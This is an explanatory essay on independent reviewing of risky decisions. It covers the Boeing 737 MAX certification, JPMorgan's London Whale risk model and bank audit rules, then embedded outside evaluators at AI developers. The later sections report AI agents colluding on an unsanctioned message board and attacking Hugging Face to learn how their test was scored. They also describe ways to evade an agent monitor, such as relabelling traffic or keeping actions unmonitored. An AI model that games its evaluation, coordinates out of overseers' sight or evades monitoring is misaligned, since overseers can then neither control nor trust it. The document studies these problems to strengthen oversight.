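Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Both crashes involved MCAS, a new automatic system that could push the aircraft's nose down because of a faulty reading from one sensor. Boeing had hurried the aircraft's development to compete with Airbus for sales.

The House Transportation Committee (2020) wrote in July that problems with delegated certification had played "key contributing roles" in the crashes. It pointed to two letters, from June 2019 and March 2020, in which the FAA told Boeing that it was investigating possible violations in the programme. Bloomberg reported that the investigations concerned "undue pressure". The FAA took the possibility seriously enough to investigate, but an investigation does not establish a violation, and the FAA sent both letters after the crashes.

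The committee's final report identified causes besides the delegation. The House Transportation Committee's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020) summarises the causes as faulty technical assumptions by Boeing's engineers, a lack of openness by its managers and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". Levin (2020), in *Boeing crashes were the “horrific culmination” of multiple mistakes, House report says*, also stresses that the investigators found no single failure responsible. The committee's majority staff wrote the report, so it represents one party's view, though it is based on an 18-month investigation.

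The three causes need different remedies. Under any reporting structure, engineers can make a bad assumption about how pilots will react, and a reviewer who shares the assumption will not catch it. Concealment hinders an independent reviewer more than a colleague in the same office, who may hear about a problem informally. Weak oversight is the cause most closely tied to the delegation, because a regulator that relies on a company's employees learns about much of the design from them.

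However, taking the work back from Boeing would not have been enough. Plane & Pilot reports that the committee also faulted the FAA for deciding in Boeing's favour after its own inspectors had recommended otherwise. Unlike the Boeing employees, these inspectors were independent of the company, but other people at the FAA could overrule them.

Congress changed the arrangement in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The FAA must now approve each person a manufacturer newly selects for this work, and the act makes it unlawful for the manufacturer's supervisors to interfere with them. These rules should make it harder for a manufacturer to choose compliant reviewers or bully stubborn ones. But the reviewers still work for the company, and slow career progress is much harder to trace to one unwelcome decision than an open threat would be.

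### JPMorgan's new measure of its own risk

JPMorgan lost about $6.2 billion in 2012 on trades by its Chief Investment Office, which invested the bank's own money. The trades were in credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on how likely borrowers are to repay. They became known as the "London Whale" trades because of their size.

The bank limited the office's risk partly through value at risk, an estimate of the loss that a portfolio should exceed only rarely, for example on one trading day in twenty. In January 2012 the office helped introduce a new model for calculating it. Insider Monkey's *JPMorgan Chase & Co. (JPM)*, a summary of the later Senate investigation, reports that the new model cut the measured risk by 50% overnight.

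A change like this loosens the limit without anyone raising it. Suppose the limit is 100 and the old model puts the risk at 110, so the office is in breach and has to sell something. If the new model puts the risk of the same portfolio at 55, the office can keep everything and expand its positions by about 80% before it reaches the limit. Mother Jones' *I Can’t Keep This Going* says that the purpose of the change was to avoid the limits.

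A lower number alone is not evidence of manipulation, because the old model could have been too cautious. The way the bank introduced the new model is more damaging. A risk committee approved it, but the bank never built the automated system needed to run it. Staff calculated the figures on spreadsheets, a process that an internal review group called "error prone", according to CFO, a magazine for finance executives. The bank stopped using the model in May 2012.

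Other measures gave better warnings. One risk model indicated that losses could reach $6.3 billion, which was almost exactly right, but a risk manager in the office dismissed the figure as "garbage". Another group of risk measures reached about 270% of the permitted amount by February, and the head of the office, Ina Drew, agreed to raise the limit. It is therefore doubtful that a sound value-at-risk model would have prevented the losses, since the office might have had its limit raised again.

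#### Reviewers at every level

The bank's Chief Investment Office had its own risk managers, a risk committee and a group that checked how traders valued their positions. Approval for the new measure went as high as Jamie Dimon, the bank's chief executive. But the risk committee met infrequently, and the office's chief risk officer, appointed early in 2012, was still learning the job while the traders built up the positions. These details come from the bank's own inquiry, as reported in CFO. The inquiry also found that some risk managers did not think they were independent enough to challenge the office, a finding the bank had little reason to invent.

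The value of these contracts was partly a matter of judgement, so someone had to check the traders' figures. The valuation group that did this belonged to the same office as the traders. According to an order by the SEC, the American securities regulator, the group was also ineffective, which was part of the reason the bank failed to detect and report the full losses from the first quarter. According to Mother Jones, the Senate report found that managers had pressed traders to understate losses by about $660 million over several months.

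The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency was responsible for supervising the bank. The Los Angeles Times (2013) reports that Senate investigators accused JPMorgan of hiding losses and dodging oversight, but also criticised the regulator for failing to discover the trades and investigate them properly. Concealment only partly excuses the regulator, because JPMorgan had sent it reports that revealed hundreds of breaches of the bank's risk limits. Officials told the Senate hearing that they had concentrated on parts of the bank they considered riskier, and one agreed that the new way of measuring risk should have been a red flag. In 2011, less than a year before the change, American bank supervisors had issued guidance calling for independent review of such models.

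The spreadsheets were a technical failure and the unread warnings were a failure of supervision, but the office's control over its own risk judgement explains more of what happened in between. Its managers could dismiss an alarming estimate and raise a limit without first convincing anyone outside the office. Running the old model beside the new one for several months and reporting both figures would have been a simple way to help an outsider notice the problem. An AI developer could do the same when it replaces a safety test shortly before a launch, since it should explain why a model fails the old test but passes the new one.

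One proposal to American regulators after the losses was to limit banks' discretion over their risk models and promote standardised ones. This would prevent a trading office from halving its measured risk by choosing a different formula. But if a standard model underestimates a risk, every bank that uses it will make the same error at the same time.

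## Separating evaluators from decision-makers inside a company

NASA had a safety office and JPMorgan had risk managers, but these reviewers did not stop the decisions that led to disaster. A company can put its evaluators in their own department and still leave them dependent on the people they check. The effect of separation depends on who manages the evaluators and pays for their work, what power they have over a deployment, whether they can take concerns to the board, and when the passing thresholds are set.

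### Managers, budgets and pay

Giving evaluators a separate manager mainly protects the choice of tests and the reporting of bad news, since the head of the project can no longer shorten a test or settle an objection in private. If the evaluators' and project team's reporting lines meet higher in the company, disputes are harder to hide, but the person who settles them is likely to know less about the model. Separate management doesn't remove the effect of luck on scores, which requires fresh tests or a statistical correction.

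Control of the budget affects how thorough the tests are. NASA's programmes paid the field centres for their safety work, and Hegseth was able to halve the Pentagon's testing office even though it remained legally separate. AI evaluators mostly lack computing time, working days and access to versions of the model without safeguards. The board could approve an allocation of all three once a year and forbid executives to cut it when a training run goes over budget.

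Pay and promotion affect how evaluators read an ambiguous result. Companies should remove bonuses that depend on the launch, but that isn't enough, because agents paid a flat fee in the valuation experiments still favoured their clients. Evaluators should therefore also not help present the case for the model. Those who own company shares gain from a successful launch whatever their bonus. Paying them more in cash and less in shares would reduce that stake, though it could make hiring harder while the share price is rising. Paying them for each fault they find would bias them towards finding faults and fill their reports with trivial ones.

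### Advice or a veto

Giving evaluators a veto counters executives' stake in deployment. Suppose, with invented numbers, that executives deciding alone would approve 95% of safe models and 40% of unsafe ones, while evaluators would approve 90% of the safe models and 20% of the unsafe ones.

| Who must agree | Unsafe models approved | Safe models approved |
|---|---|---|
| Executives alone | 40% | 95% |
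| Both, if their errors are unrelated | 8% | 85.5% |
| Both, if executives accept everything the evaluators accept | 20% | 90% |

The veto helps in both cases, but much more when the evaluators have evidence of their own and don't make the same mistakes as the executives. It also stops more safe models.

One advantage of advice over a veto is that an adviser can raise a minor doubt for the executive to weigh with everything else. An evaluator with a veto has to decide whether that doubt justifies stopping a launch, and may keep quiet if it doesn't. A reasonable compromise is to let the evaluator suspend a deployment until the board rules on it. The evaluator should be more willing to suspend a deployment than to veto it, because a suspension is less drastic, and the executive can't simply overrule the suspension.

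### Pass marks fixed in advance

Setting the pass thresholds before anyone sees a result prevents a team from changing them, switching to an easier test, or retesting until the model passes. The evaluators should set these thresholds, because in the experiments on failing products, stopping rules already set for executives helped more than rules executives made for themselves, which did little good. The written rules need to cover how many attempts are allowed, how hard testers must try to elicit dangerous abilities, and what happens if a result is inconclusive.

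Models improve so quickly that some safety thresholds will be out of date within months. A company can let evaluators tighten a threshold at any time but require the board's agreement to loosen one, and report the results under both the old and new thresholds. No list of tests covers every danger. The testers who felt uneasy about the GPT-4o update in April 2025 could not cite a failed test, so the head of evaluation also needs the right to object for reasons that were not written down beforehand.

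### Three lines and internal audit

Banks and most other listed companies divide responsibility for risk according to the Three Lines Model, in which each "line" is a role. Applied to an AI developer, the roles would be roughly these:

- Project teams build the model and are responsible for managing its risks.
- A risk function gives them expert help, monitors them and challenges their judgement. Safety evaluators would normally belong here.
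- Internal audit checks whether the project teams and the risk function are doing this properly, and reports to the board.

*Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) distinguishes the chief risk officer, who tells the board how large the risks are, from the head of internal audit, who tells it how far it can trust that assessment. With a virology test, for example, an auditor would ask how the team chose the test, whether it left out any results and whether the company followed its own safety framework, but would not usually repeat the test.

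The board needs internal audit because part-time directors otherwise depend on what executives tell them. Schuett gives the example of OpenAI's board, which dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, reportedly because directors felt he had withheld important information. Schuett admits that it is hard to tell what internal audit would have changed. Auditors could also sit in on discussions of test results, question convenient interpretations, and receive complaints from staff who are afraid of their own managers. The company would find it easier to trust auditors than outsiders with dangerous technical details.

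Schuett concedes that internal auditors annoy people and cause delay. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before it released GPT-4, and Schuett thinks auditors would plausibly have found flaws in its risk assessment and added weeks or months. Executives also find informal ways to influence formally independent auditors, so a company still needs outside checks. Few people know both auditing and AI. Directors can tire of reports from many reviewers, so Schuett wants the reviewers to coordinate their work and combine reports where they can.

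When Schuett wrote, none of the leading developers appeared to have an internal audit function. The European Code of Practice has since called for that kind of assurance. Schuett cites studies that link internal audit with stronger controls and less fraud, but they cover other industries, so its value at an AI developer is still debatable. For a company that releases models every few weeks, the most serious concern is that audits would cause delays. Auditing the process and a sample of releases, rather than every model, would probably address this.

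### "Effective challenge" at American banks

Bank supervisors have given more detailed advice about who should check a model, meaning here a quantitative method such as JPMorgan's formula for value at risk. The Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) asked for "effective challenge", which is critical analysis by objective, informed people who can find a model's limitations and get it changed. (The OCC is the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, JPMorgan's supervisor.) Effective challenge depended on three things:

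- Incentives. The people who validated a model should generally not have built it, should not use it, and should have no stake in whether it passed. Banks could tie their pay to the quality of their reviews.
- Competence. They needed the technical skill to analyse the model and had to know the business that used it.
- Influence. They needed explicit authority to challenge developers and to take their findings higher, and a superior with enough standing to get problems fixed.

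The bank supervisors wanted to judge independence by results, such as a record of cases in which a bank had changed a model because of a review, rather than take separate reporting lines as proof of it. An AI developer could apply the same test by counting how often its evaluators' findings changed or delayed a deployment. The supervisors also warned that people who use a model seldom question output that favours them.

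On 17 April 2026 the supervisors replaced the 2011 text with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The new version keeps effective challenge, including the need for expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and the standing to bring about change. It drops the advice on validators' pay and the advice that they should have no stake in the outcome. Under the new guidance, the quality of validation depends on how rigorous the review is "rather than on organizational structure". A bank may also use a model before validation in some circumstances, such as an urgent business need, if it adds suitable controls.

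The new guidance is not enforceable. Supervisors will not criticize a bank solely for ignoring it, though they can still act against unsafe practices. The guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents as too new and fast-changing, so an AI developer can borrow ideas from it but can't claim it as the standard for testing a chatbot. According to *Hopes, fears and ‘mass confusion’* (2026), a trade press article, one of the largest industry groups had lobbied to end the 2011 guidance, while the banks' own model risk managers wanted to keep it. Both had an interest in the outcome, since the 2011 guidance cost banks money and gave those managers authority.

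The older guidance did not prevent failures either. It described spreadsheets as particularly prone to error, but JPMorgan ran its new risk model on them the following year.

### Banks with stronger risk functions

Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, tested whether banks whose risk function had higher standing had fewer extreme losses. They studied 72 large American bank holding companies, which held 78% of the banking system's assets in 2007. They used annual filings to build a six-part index: whether the company had a chief risk officer, whether that officer was an executive, whether the officer was among the five best-paid executives, how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's, whether the board's risk committee had an independent director with financial experience, and whether that committee met more often than average.

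They measured extreme losses as the average fall in each company's shares on the worst 5% of trading days in a year. The overall average was 4.7%. A company one standard deviation higher on the index had losses about 5.4% smaller the following year, which means an average fall of roughly 4.4%. When they compared each company only with itself over time, the difference was 13.2%, or a fall of about 4.1%. Companies that scored higher before the financial crisis also had fewer bad loans and better profits in 2007 and 2008.

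Cautious banks may both take fewer risks and hire stronger risk officers, so the officers may not be the reason for the lower risk. Banks with large losses in the 1998 Russian crisis had weaker risk functions in the following decade and did not strengthen them more than other banks did, which suggests that a bank's culture lasts. Comparing each bank with itself over time controls for a constant culture, but not for a change in attitude that leads a bank to cut its risks and promote its risk officer together. Ellul and Yerramilli tried to address this by predicting each bank's index from changes at other banks of similar size. The results held, but Ellul and Yerramilli still describe the two explanations as very difficult to tell apart.

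The study also doesn't establish which part of the arrangement a company should copy. In the crisis years, higher profits were associated mainly with a powerful chief risk officer, while smaller extreme losses and fewer bad loans were associated mainly with an experienced, active board committee. In the comparison of each company with itself over time, neither part had a significant effect alone. By 2008 every company in the sample had a chief risk officer, so appointing one evidently didn't distinguish the safer banks. Shareholders rewarded a strong risk function only during the crisis, so executives who set one up in good years have little reason to expect a higher share price.

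### One neutral investigator or two advocates

A company could ask one neutral person to look for evidence on both sides of a decision, or assign one person to each side, like a prosecutor and a defence lawyer. *Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) gives a reason to prefer assigning one person to each side, which *Sequential Advocacy* (Beniers, Dur and Swank, 2003) restates and extends. An employer can easily verify which decision the company took, but not how much effort someone put into finding evidence, so in the model, rewards depend on the decision.

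Suppose a developer plans to release a model to a limited group of customers. It would withhold the model if there were evidence that the model is more dangerous than expected, and release it to everyone if there were evidence that it is safer than expected. If there were both kinds of evidence, or neither, the developer would keep to its plan. Searching for either kind takes the searcher one unit of effort and succeeds 40% of the time.

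A lone investigator should earn nothing when the company keeps to its plan, since paying them then would also reward someone who never looked. If the investigator searches one side, the plan changes 40% of the time. Searching both sides raises this only to 48% (2 × 0.4 × 0.6), because findings on opposite sides cancel out. The second search costs 1 and adds 8 percentage points, so the reward for a change of plan has to be at least 12.5 (1 ÷ 0.08) to make it worthwhile. The company then pays 6 on average (0.48 × 12.5) for work that costs 2.

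If the company instead assigns each side to a different person and rewards each only when the decision goes their way, an advocate wins when they find something and the other doesn't, which happens 24% of the time. A reward of about 4.2 is enough to motivate each advocate, and the company pays 2 on average for the two searches. If each search succeeded at least half the time, no reward that depends only on the decision would persuade a lone investigator to do both.

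The timing of the searches also affects how much the company must pay. When both advocates search at once and one finds something early, the other can at best restore the original plan, so the company must also pay for that outcome or the other advocate will stop searching. Beniers and colleagues show that the advocates can therefore earn more than is needed to compensate them for their effort. If a search succeeds 40% of the time at first and 33% on a second attempt, their formulas give each advocate a surplus of 1.4. If one advocate finishes before the other starts, the surplus falls to 0.2, but the work takes four periods instead of two.

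This is a fairly good argument for having the project team present its case for safety before the evaluators attack it, but a weaker one for paying evaluators according to the decision. In the model, nobody can hide or invent evidence, but a team that controls its own tests can. The company also has much less need for advocates if it can judge the search for evidence directly, by reading test logs and checking later whether the evaluators missed anything. The valuation experiments showed that advocates come to believe their own side, so somebody else should weigh what they find.

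### When separation fails

Evaluators who work separately from the developers learn less about the model, and learn it later. A company can address this by putting safety engineers inside the project to test snapshots and fix faults, while a separate team reads their records and makes the final judgement. The 2011 bank guidance similarly allowed developers to do some of the validation themselves if an independent party reviewed their work and ran additional checks. Such an arrangement requires a second group of specialists and some repeated tests, which a small developer may not be able to afford.

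Giving the head of evaluation a veto can also change who gets the job. A chief executive can ignore an awkward adviser, so has little reason to avoid appointing one. Once the post carries a veto, the chief executive has a reason to look for someone agreeable, and the company may end up with a less candid evaluator. The board should therefore choose the head of evaluation for a fixed term, and only the board should be able to dismiss that person. A fixed term also means that a successor will review the same files, and expecting such a review made the Argentine loan officers more honest. But a head of evaluation who takes the blame for every accident and never for a needless delay may block too much, so later reviews should look for mistaken refusals as well as mistaken approvals.

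The power to veto a release makes little difference if the person who holds it can't tell when to use it. Suppose 95% of models are safe and, as in the earlier example of a tester and an approver, approval makes sense above an 80% chance of safety. A head of evaluation with no other evidence will approve every model, just as if there were no veto. If the same person has a test that catches 60% of unsafe models and wrongly flags 5% of safe ones, a warning lowers the chance that the model is safe to 61%, which is low enough to justify a veto. NASA's safety staff were closer to the position of the evaluator without a test, because they couldn't run detailed analyses of their own.

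Evaluators also need a reason to investigate thoroughly. Stephenson points out in *Information Acquisition and Institutional Design* that public officials' private incentives to gather information may not match society's interest in having them gather it. Similarly, a head of evaluation who expects the board to give way every time has little reason to spend a month looking for faults.

If evaluators only advise, executives can ignore their objections. Requiring executives to answer each objection in writing, with a copy to the board, makes that harder. The company should also record each time it overrules the evaluators and check later how the model behaved. The 2011 bank guidance recommended a similar check when staff overrode a model's output, because overrides that keep turning out well suggest that the model needs revision. Similarly, if models that fall below a pass mark keep proving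 harmless, the mark may be too strict.

### A developer that releases a model every two months

The following calendar is an invented example for a developer with a 60-day cycle. The board's safety committee appoints the head of evaluation for three years and approves the team's budget. The chief executive decides on deployment, and the head of evaluation can suspend it.

| Day | Who acts | What they do |
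|---|---|---|
| 1 | Head of evaluation | Files the tests, pass marks and permitted attempts with internal audit |
| 2–25 | Safety engineers in the project | Test snapshots, fix faults and log every run, including failures |
| 10–14 | Evaluation team | Screens an early version before staff outside the project may use it |
| 26 | Project lead | Freezes one candidate and hands it over with a written safety case, the rejected candidates' scores and a version without safeguards |
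| 27–54 | Evaluation team | Tests the frozen model with new questions and looks for holes in the safety case |
| 56 | Head of evaluation | Sends the same report to the chief executive and the safety committee |
| 58 | Chief executive | Approves, restricts or refuses deployment, and answers any objections in writing |
| 60 | Project lead | Releases the model, unless someone has stopped it |

The main tests take four weeks, which matches the European code's 20 business days. The evaluators have most of the other month to write new tests. The screen on days 10–14 is much shorter, so internal use should begin with a limited group and close monitoring. If a result is inconclusive, the company assumes the model has the dangerous ability and applies the stronger safeguards.

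Suppose the frozen model scores 92.2 on refusing dangerous requests, below the pass mark of 93, and the project lead complains that some questions were faulty. The evaluation team checks them and reports the score with and without the disputed questions. If the head of evaluation still isn't satisfied, they suspend the deployment on day 56. The chief executive can accept this or appeal by day 58.

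The safety committee must hear an appeal by day 63. It questions the project lead and the head of evaluation, and spends part of the meeting with the head of evaluation alone. It can uphold the suspension, allow a limited release or lift the suspension, and it gives its reasons in writing. If the committee fails to meet, the suspension stands, so nobody can end it by delaying the meeting. The head of evaluation can also cut off internal use at once if the later tests reveal a danger that the short screen missed, and the chief executive can appeal that decision in the same way.

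The project team may prefer to fix the model. Each real change allows one new attempt, with new questions and ten working days of testing, and the earlier failure stays in the report. If repairs start on day 58 and take a week, two weeks of tests would delay the release to about day 80. By then the next model is only 40 days away, and the company may decide to skip this one. A fast release schedule puts pressure on evaluators, but it also means that a refusal sets the company back less than it would if there were only one big launch a year.

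A safety engineer who thinks the head of evaluation has passed a dangerous model can go to internal audit, which reports to the board. Every quarter the auditors also pick one release at random and compare its test logs with the ratings filed on day 1. Because the choice is random, a team can't avoid the audit by giving its model a good rating. If the committee has lifted a suspension, the auditors check six months later how that model behaved in use, and the directors who lifted the suspension must read the findings.

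## Bringing in evaluators from outside the company

Even a head of evaluation who can suspend a launch works for the developer and shares its interest in selling the model, but an outside evaluator may have no such interest. Outsiders may also notice problems that staff miss, which makes their second opinion more useful. Readers who can't examine a model themselves have better reason to trust an evaluator who gains nothing from its release.

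Outside evaluators can also develop conflicts of interest. A developer may choose evaluators known for mild reports, pay them, limit what they see, or edit what they publish. The evaluators may hope for another contract or a job. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* warns that a company that can choose when to invite reviewers may invite them mainly when it expects good findings.

### What it costs an evaluator to report a fault

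Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer pays an evaluator 100 a year and the evaluator finds a serious fault. If the evaluator reports it, there is a 50% chance that the developer will hire somebody else next year, so reporting costs the evaluator 50 on average. If the evaluator hides it, there is a 10% chance that a second evaluator will repeat the work and expose the first, who would lose 300 in other business. Hiding the fault therefore costs 30 on average, so an evaluator who cared only about money would hide it.

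More frequent rechecks would change this, as would removing the developer's power to reward a favorable report. For example, a common fund could pay every evaluator the same fee, and a lottery could assign evaluators to developers.

| Arrangement | Average cost of reporting the fault | Average cost of hiding it |
|---|---|---|
| Developer chooses and pays; 10% chance of a recheck | 50 | 30 |
| Developer chooses and pays; 20% chance of a recheck | 50 | 60 |
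| Fund pays and lottery assigns; no rechecks | 0 | 0 |
| Fund pays and lottery assigns; 10% chance of a recheck | 0 | 30 |

The fund and the lottery remove the reason to lie, but without rechecks, an evaluator who barely looks earns the same 100 as one who works hard. Even occasional rechecks are enough to fix this.

Assigning AI evaluators by lottery is difficult because few organisations are qualified and each needs time to learn a developer's systems. With a new draw every few months, that knowledge would be lost. Less of it would be lost if the lottery only decided who did the rechecks.

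Evaluators also need access to developers, which a fund can't supply. METR, a non-profit, raised about $71 million in funding commitments in six months, according to its *Updates*. An organisation with that much money can probably survive a quarrel with one developer, but it can't study the inside of a company that has shut it out. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, said in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* that evaluators know they give something up for their privileged access, whether or not anybody says so.

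### The first embedded assessments

Most outside evaluators have tested models remotely, without seeing the systems around them. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) report that evaluators often get limited access, information and time. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* describes an earlier case. METR's predecessor, ARC, tested GPT-4 before its launch and wrote that a reliable judgement would need further experiments on the final version, including fine-tuning by ARC itself.

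In an embedded assessment, evaluators work inside the developer with access close to that of its employees. METR carried out the first one in March 2026, when one of its staff spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking part of the system that monitors the company's own AI agents. The evaluator found several previously unknown weaknesses. For example, the monitoring covered only traffic labelled as coming from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, so anyone could hide an agent's traffic by changing a single setting to relabel it. METR called this flaw "highly non-obvious" to someone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure, so a remote tester would probably have missed it.

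OpenAI hosted a similar exercise from 21 July to 11 August, with one researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research, another safety non-profit. They found a way for agents to keep hundreds of their actions unmonitored, and a possible way for OpenAI's Codex agents to bypass security restrictions. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the public got only a broad summary, according to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI could redact the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what it had removed. OpenAI told the evaluators it had fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

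### Six days on the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI also let outsiders investigate its agents' July attack on Hugging Face. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examined events between 26 June and 13 July. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt is Redwood's chief scientist. They found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board. They also found that about 700 agents had joined the attack, apparently mainly to learn how OpenAI was scoring their test.

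The investigators had planned to spend two days at OpenAI. They pointed out gaps in the data, and OpenAI invited them back twice, for six days in all. They did not get fuller transcripts until the third visit, according to Reuters. They could not question the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. There was so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose output Greenblatt described as often wrong, overconfident or missing key details, according to Mother Jones.

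The investigators' report states that, except where it notes otherwise, OpenAI redacted nothing important to the conclusions. But Reuters reports that the investigators changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone after comments from OpenAI. They also acknowledged that they had worried about deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents, and that this had influenced their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting.

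This is unusually direct evidence that the hope of future access can affect a report, and it comes from the people with the most reason to play that down. Their worry was public-spirited, since a harsher report might have meant that nobody investigated the next incident. The investigators stand by their findings, and the report was damaging enough to OpenAI that they clearly did not suppress the main facts. But readers can't tell how much the investigators softened the wording, and the investigators may not know either, given how badly the agents in the valuation experiments judged their own bias.

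### The September pledges

In a September essay, Dario Amodei said Anthropic was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators. These evaluators would have ongoing access, desks, company laptops and permissions comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk teams, and could publish their main findings without the company's editorial control. On 12 September, Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would also give independent evaluators "employee-like" access.

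Later that month President Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary one-page document whose four safety measures include independent evaluation. The companies that signed were Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*. Trump has called the accord "morally binding". It does not specify who should evaluate the companies, what evaluators may see or what should happen after a bad report, so a company can honour it with a much weaker arrangement than either chief executive had promised.

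Negotiating the details was harder than the announcements suggested. Two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that as late as 5 October both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, because embedded staff might carry trade secrets to rivals. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and that its previous evaluators had controlled their own methods and conclusions. OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information, not approve whole reports.

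The fear of leaks is reasonable. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. Having evaluators work on company laptops in company offices makes leaks less likely. It helps less when a single fact, such as a detail of how a developer trains its models, is both a trade secret and evidence of a risk.

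### Where Anthropic's pledge stands

On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company laptops, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its risk assessment teams. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, they cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of Anthropic's models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require redactions in narrow categories fixed beforehand. METR may say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified.

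Anthropic has therefore largely kept Amodei's promise with one evaluator. The exclusion of architecture could matter, because some designs may make a model's reasoning much harder to monitor. If Anthropic adopted such a design, METR might notice that its tests worked less well but not be allowed to learn why.

Anthropic has three tiers of access for outside evaluators, and METR is the only one in the highest. Evaluators in the lowest tier do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish, while those in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit in the lowest tier, is reviewing the August Risk Report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights afterwards.

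Anthropic's reason for starting new evaluators at a low tier is that they must first learn how its models work and build a relationship with the company. But Anthropic decides whether SecureBio moves up while SecureBio is reviewing Anthropic's work, and at this stage SecureBio has the least freedom to publish a complaint. Anthropic could reduce the resulting pressure on SecureBio by promising the next tier after a fixed number of reviews that meet a written quality standard, whatever they conclude.

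In September, Anthropic also named Faculty, the AI business of the consultancy Accenture, as an embedded evaluator. It was still working out Faculty's access and reporting at the time.

### The three dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, at the start of October. Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR's Hugging Face investigation. The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that the company suspected the three of telling an outside safety researcher about the internal designs of its models. Security staff asked them to unlock their personal phones and found that some had set their messages with that person to disappear. A week later, OpenAI fired all three in separate meetings held at the same hour.

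OpenAI says an investigation found that three safety researchers it had fired had broken clear policies on sensitive information. In a statement quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, its research leaders wrote that the breach went beyond what the three had described, and that the decisions to fire them "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out".

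The researchers call these grounds a pretext. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him only verbally that he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, and that "talking to METR was my job", according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that Balesni was told he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations, and that he denies ever sharing the company's intellectual property. All three had voiced worries inside the company about new architectures that could make models more capable but harder to understand. In a letter to OpenAI's safety committees, they warned that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak.

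An outsider can't determine whether OpenAI was justified in dismissing the researchers. Most technology companies would dismiss someone who leaked the design of an unreleased product, and disappearing messages make it hard to confirm or rule out an employer's suspicions. But OpenAI has not said which information the researchers mishandled, and they say they never received a written explanation.

The effect on outside evaluation doesn't depend entirely on who is right. Embedded evaluators learn much from staff who tell them where to look. Employees who saw METR's main contact lose his job, but don't know which conversation was unacceptable, have good reason to say less. Written rules on what staff may tell evaluators would protect both the company's secrets and the people who help with the assessment.

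The researchers also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to break with METR, but OpenAI signed a new agreement with METR about six weeks later.

### OpenAI's November pilot

On 16 November OpenAI announced embedded assessments by four organisations. The table draws on the terms that Mowshowitz quotes from the announcements.

| Evaluator | Task | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Check whether models could secretly work against their developers' intentions, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months; agreed claims, models and periods only |
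| METR | Look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) | One training run; a broader study of monitoring awaits agreement on its scope |
| Transluce | Judge the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; no publication of results about models used only internally |
| Goodfire | Analyse the inside of models during training, to find and fix faults | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some published findings |

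These tasks deal with serious risks, and OpenAI didn't have to give outsiders this much. But Goodfire's work is closer to technical help than to an audit. Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The refusal suggests some independence, though an evaluator has an obvious reason to stay on good terms with a company that might one day buy it.

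Apollo's arrangement differs most clearly from Anthropic's with METR in how evaluators talk to staff and what they may do with what they hear.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Promise in September | Ongoing access comparable to that of internal risk teams | "Employee-like" access |
| Information | Roughly what the risk teams see, apart from the excluded categories | What the agreed claims require; OpenAI may withhold material for technical, security or intellectual property reasons |
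| Staff | May share information as they would with a colleague | Apollo may discuss substance only with staff whom OpenAI has approved, but can ask for others |
| Publication | No veto; redactions in narrow, predefined categories | Two reports; OpenAI may request redactions of confidential material, including evidence for the conclusions |
| Disagreements | METR can publicly question redactions | Apollo can explain how redactions or refusals limit its conclusions |

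OpenAI has agreed not to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. But Apollo cannot publish something it learned from a conversation with an employee unless it can establish the fact independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. For example, an engineer might mention that a monitor was switched off for a week. If the logs don't show this and OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can report that OpenAI declined and that this limits its conclusions, but it can't report the engineer's account. The rule protects OpenAI from published hearsay, but it also gives OpenAI considerable control over evidence that exists only in people's memories.

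#### OpenAI's reasons and the critics' case

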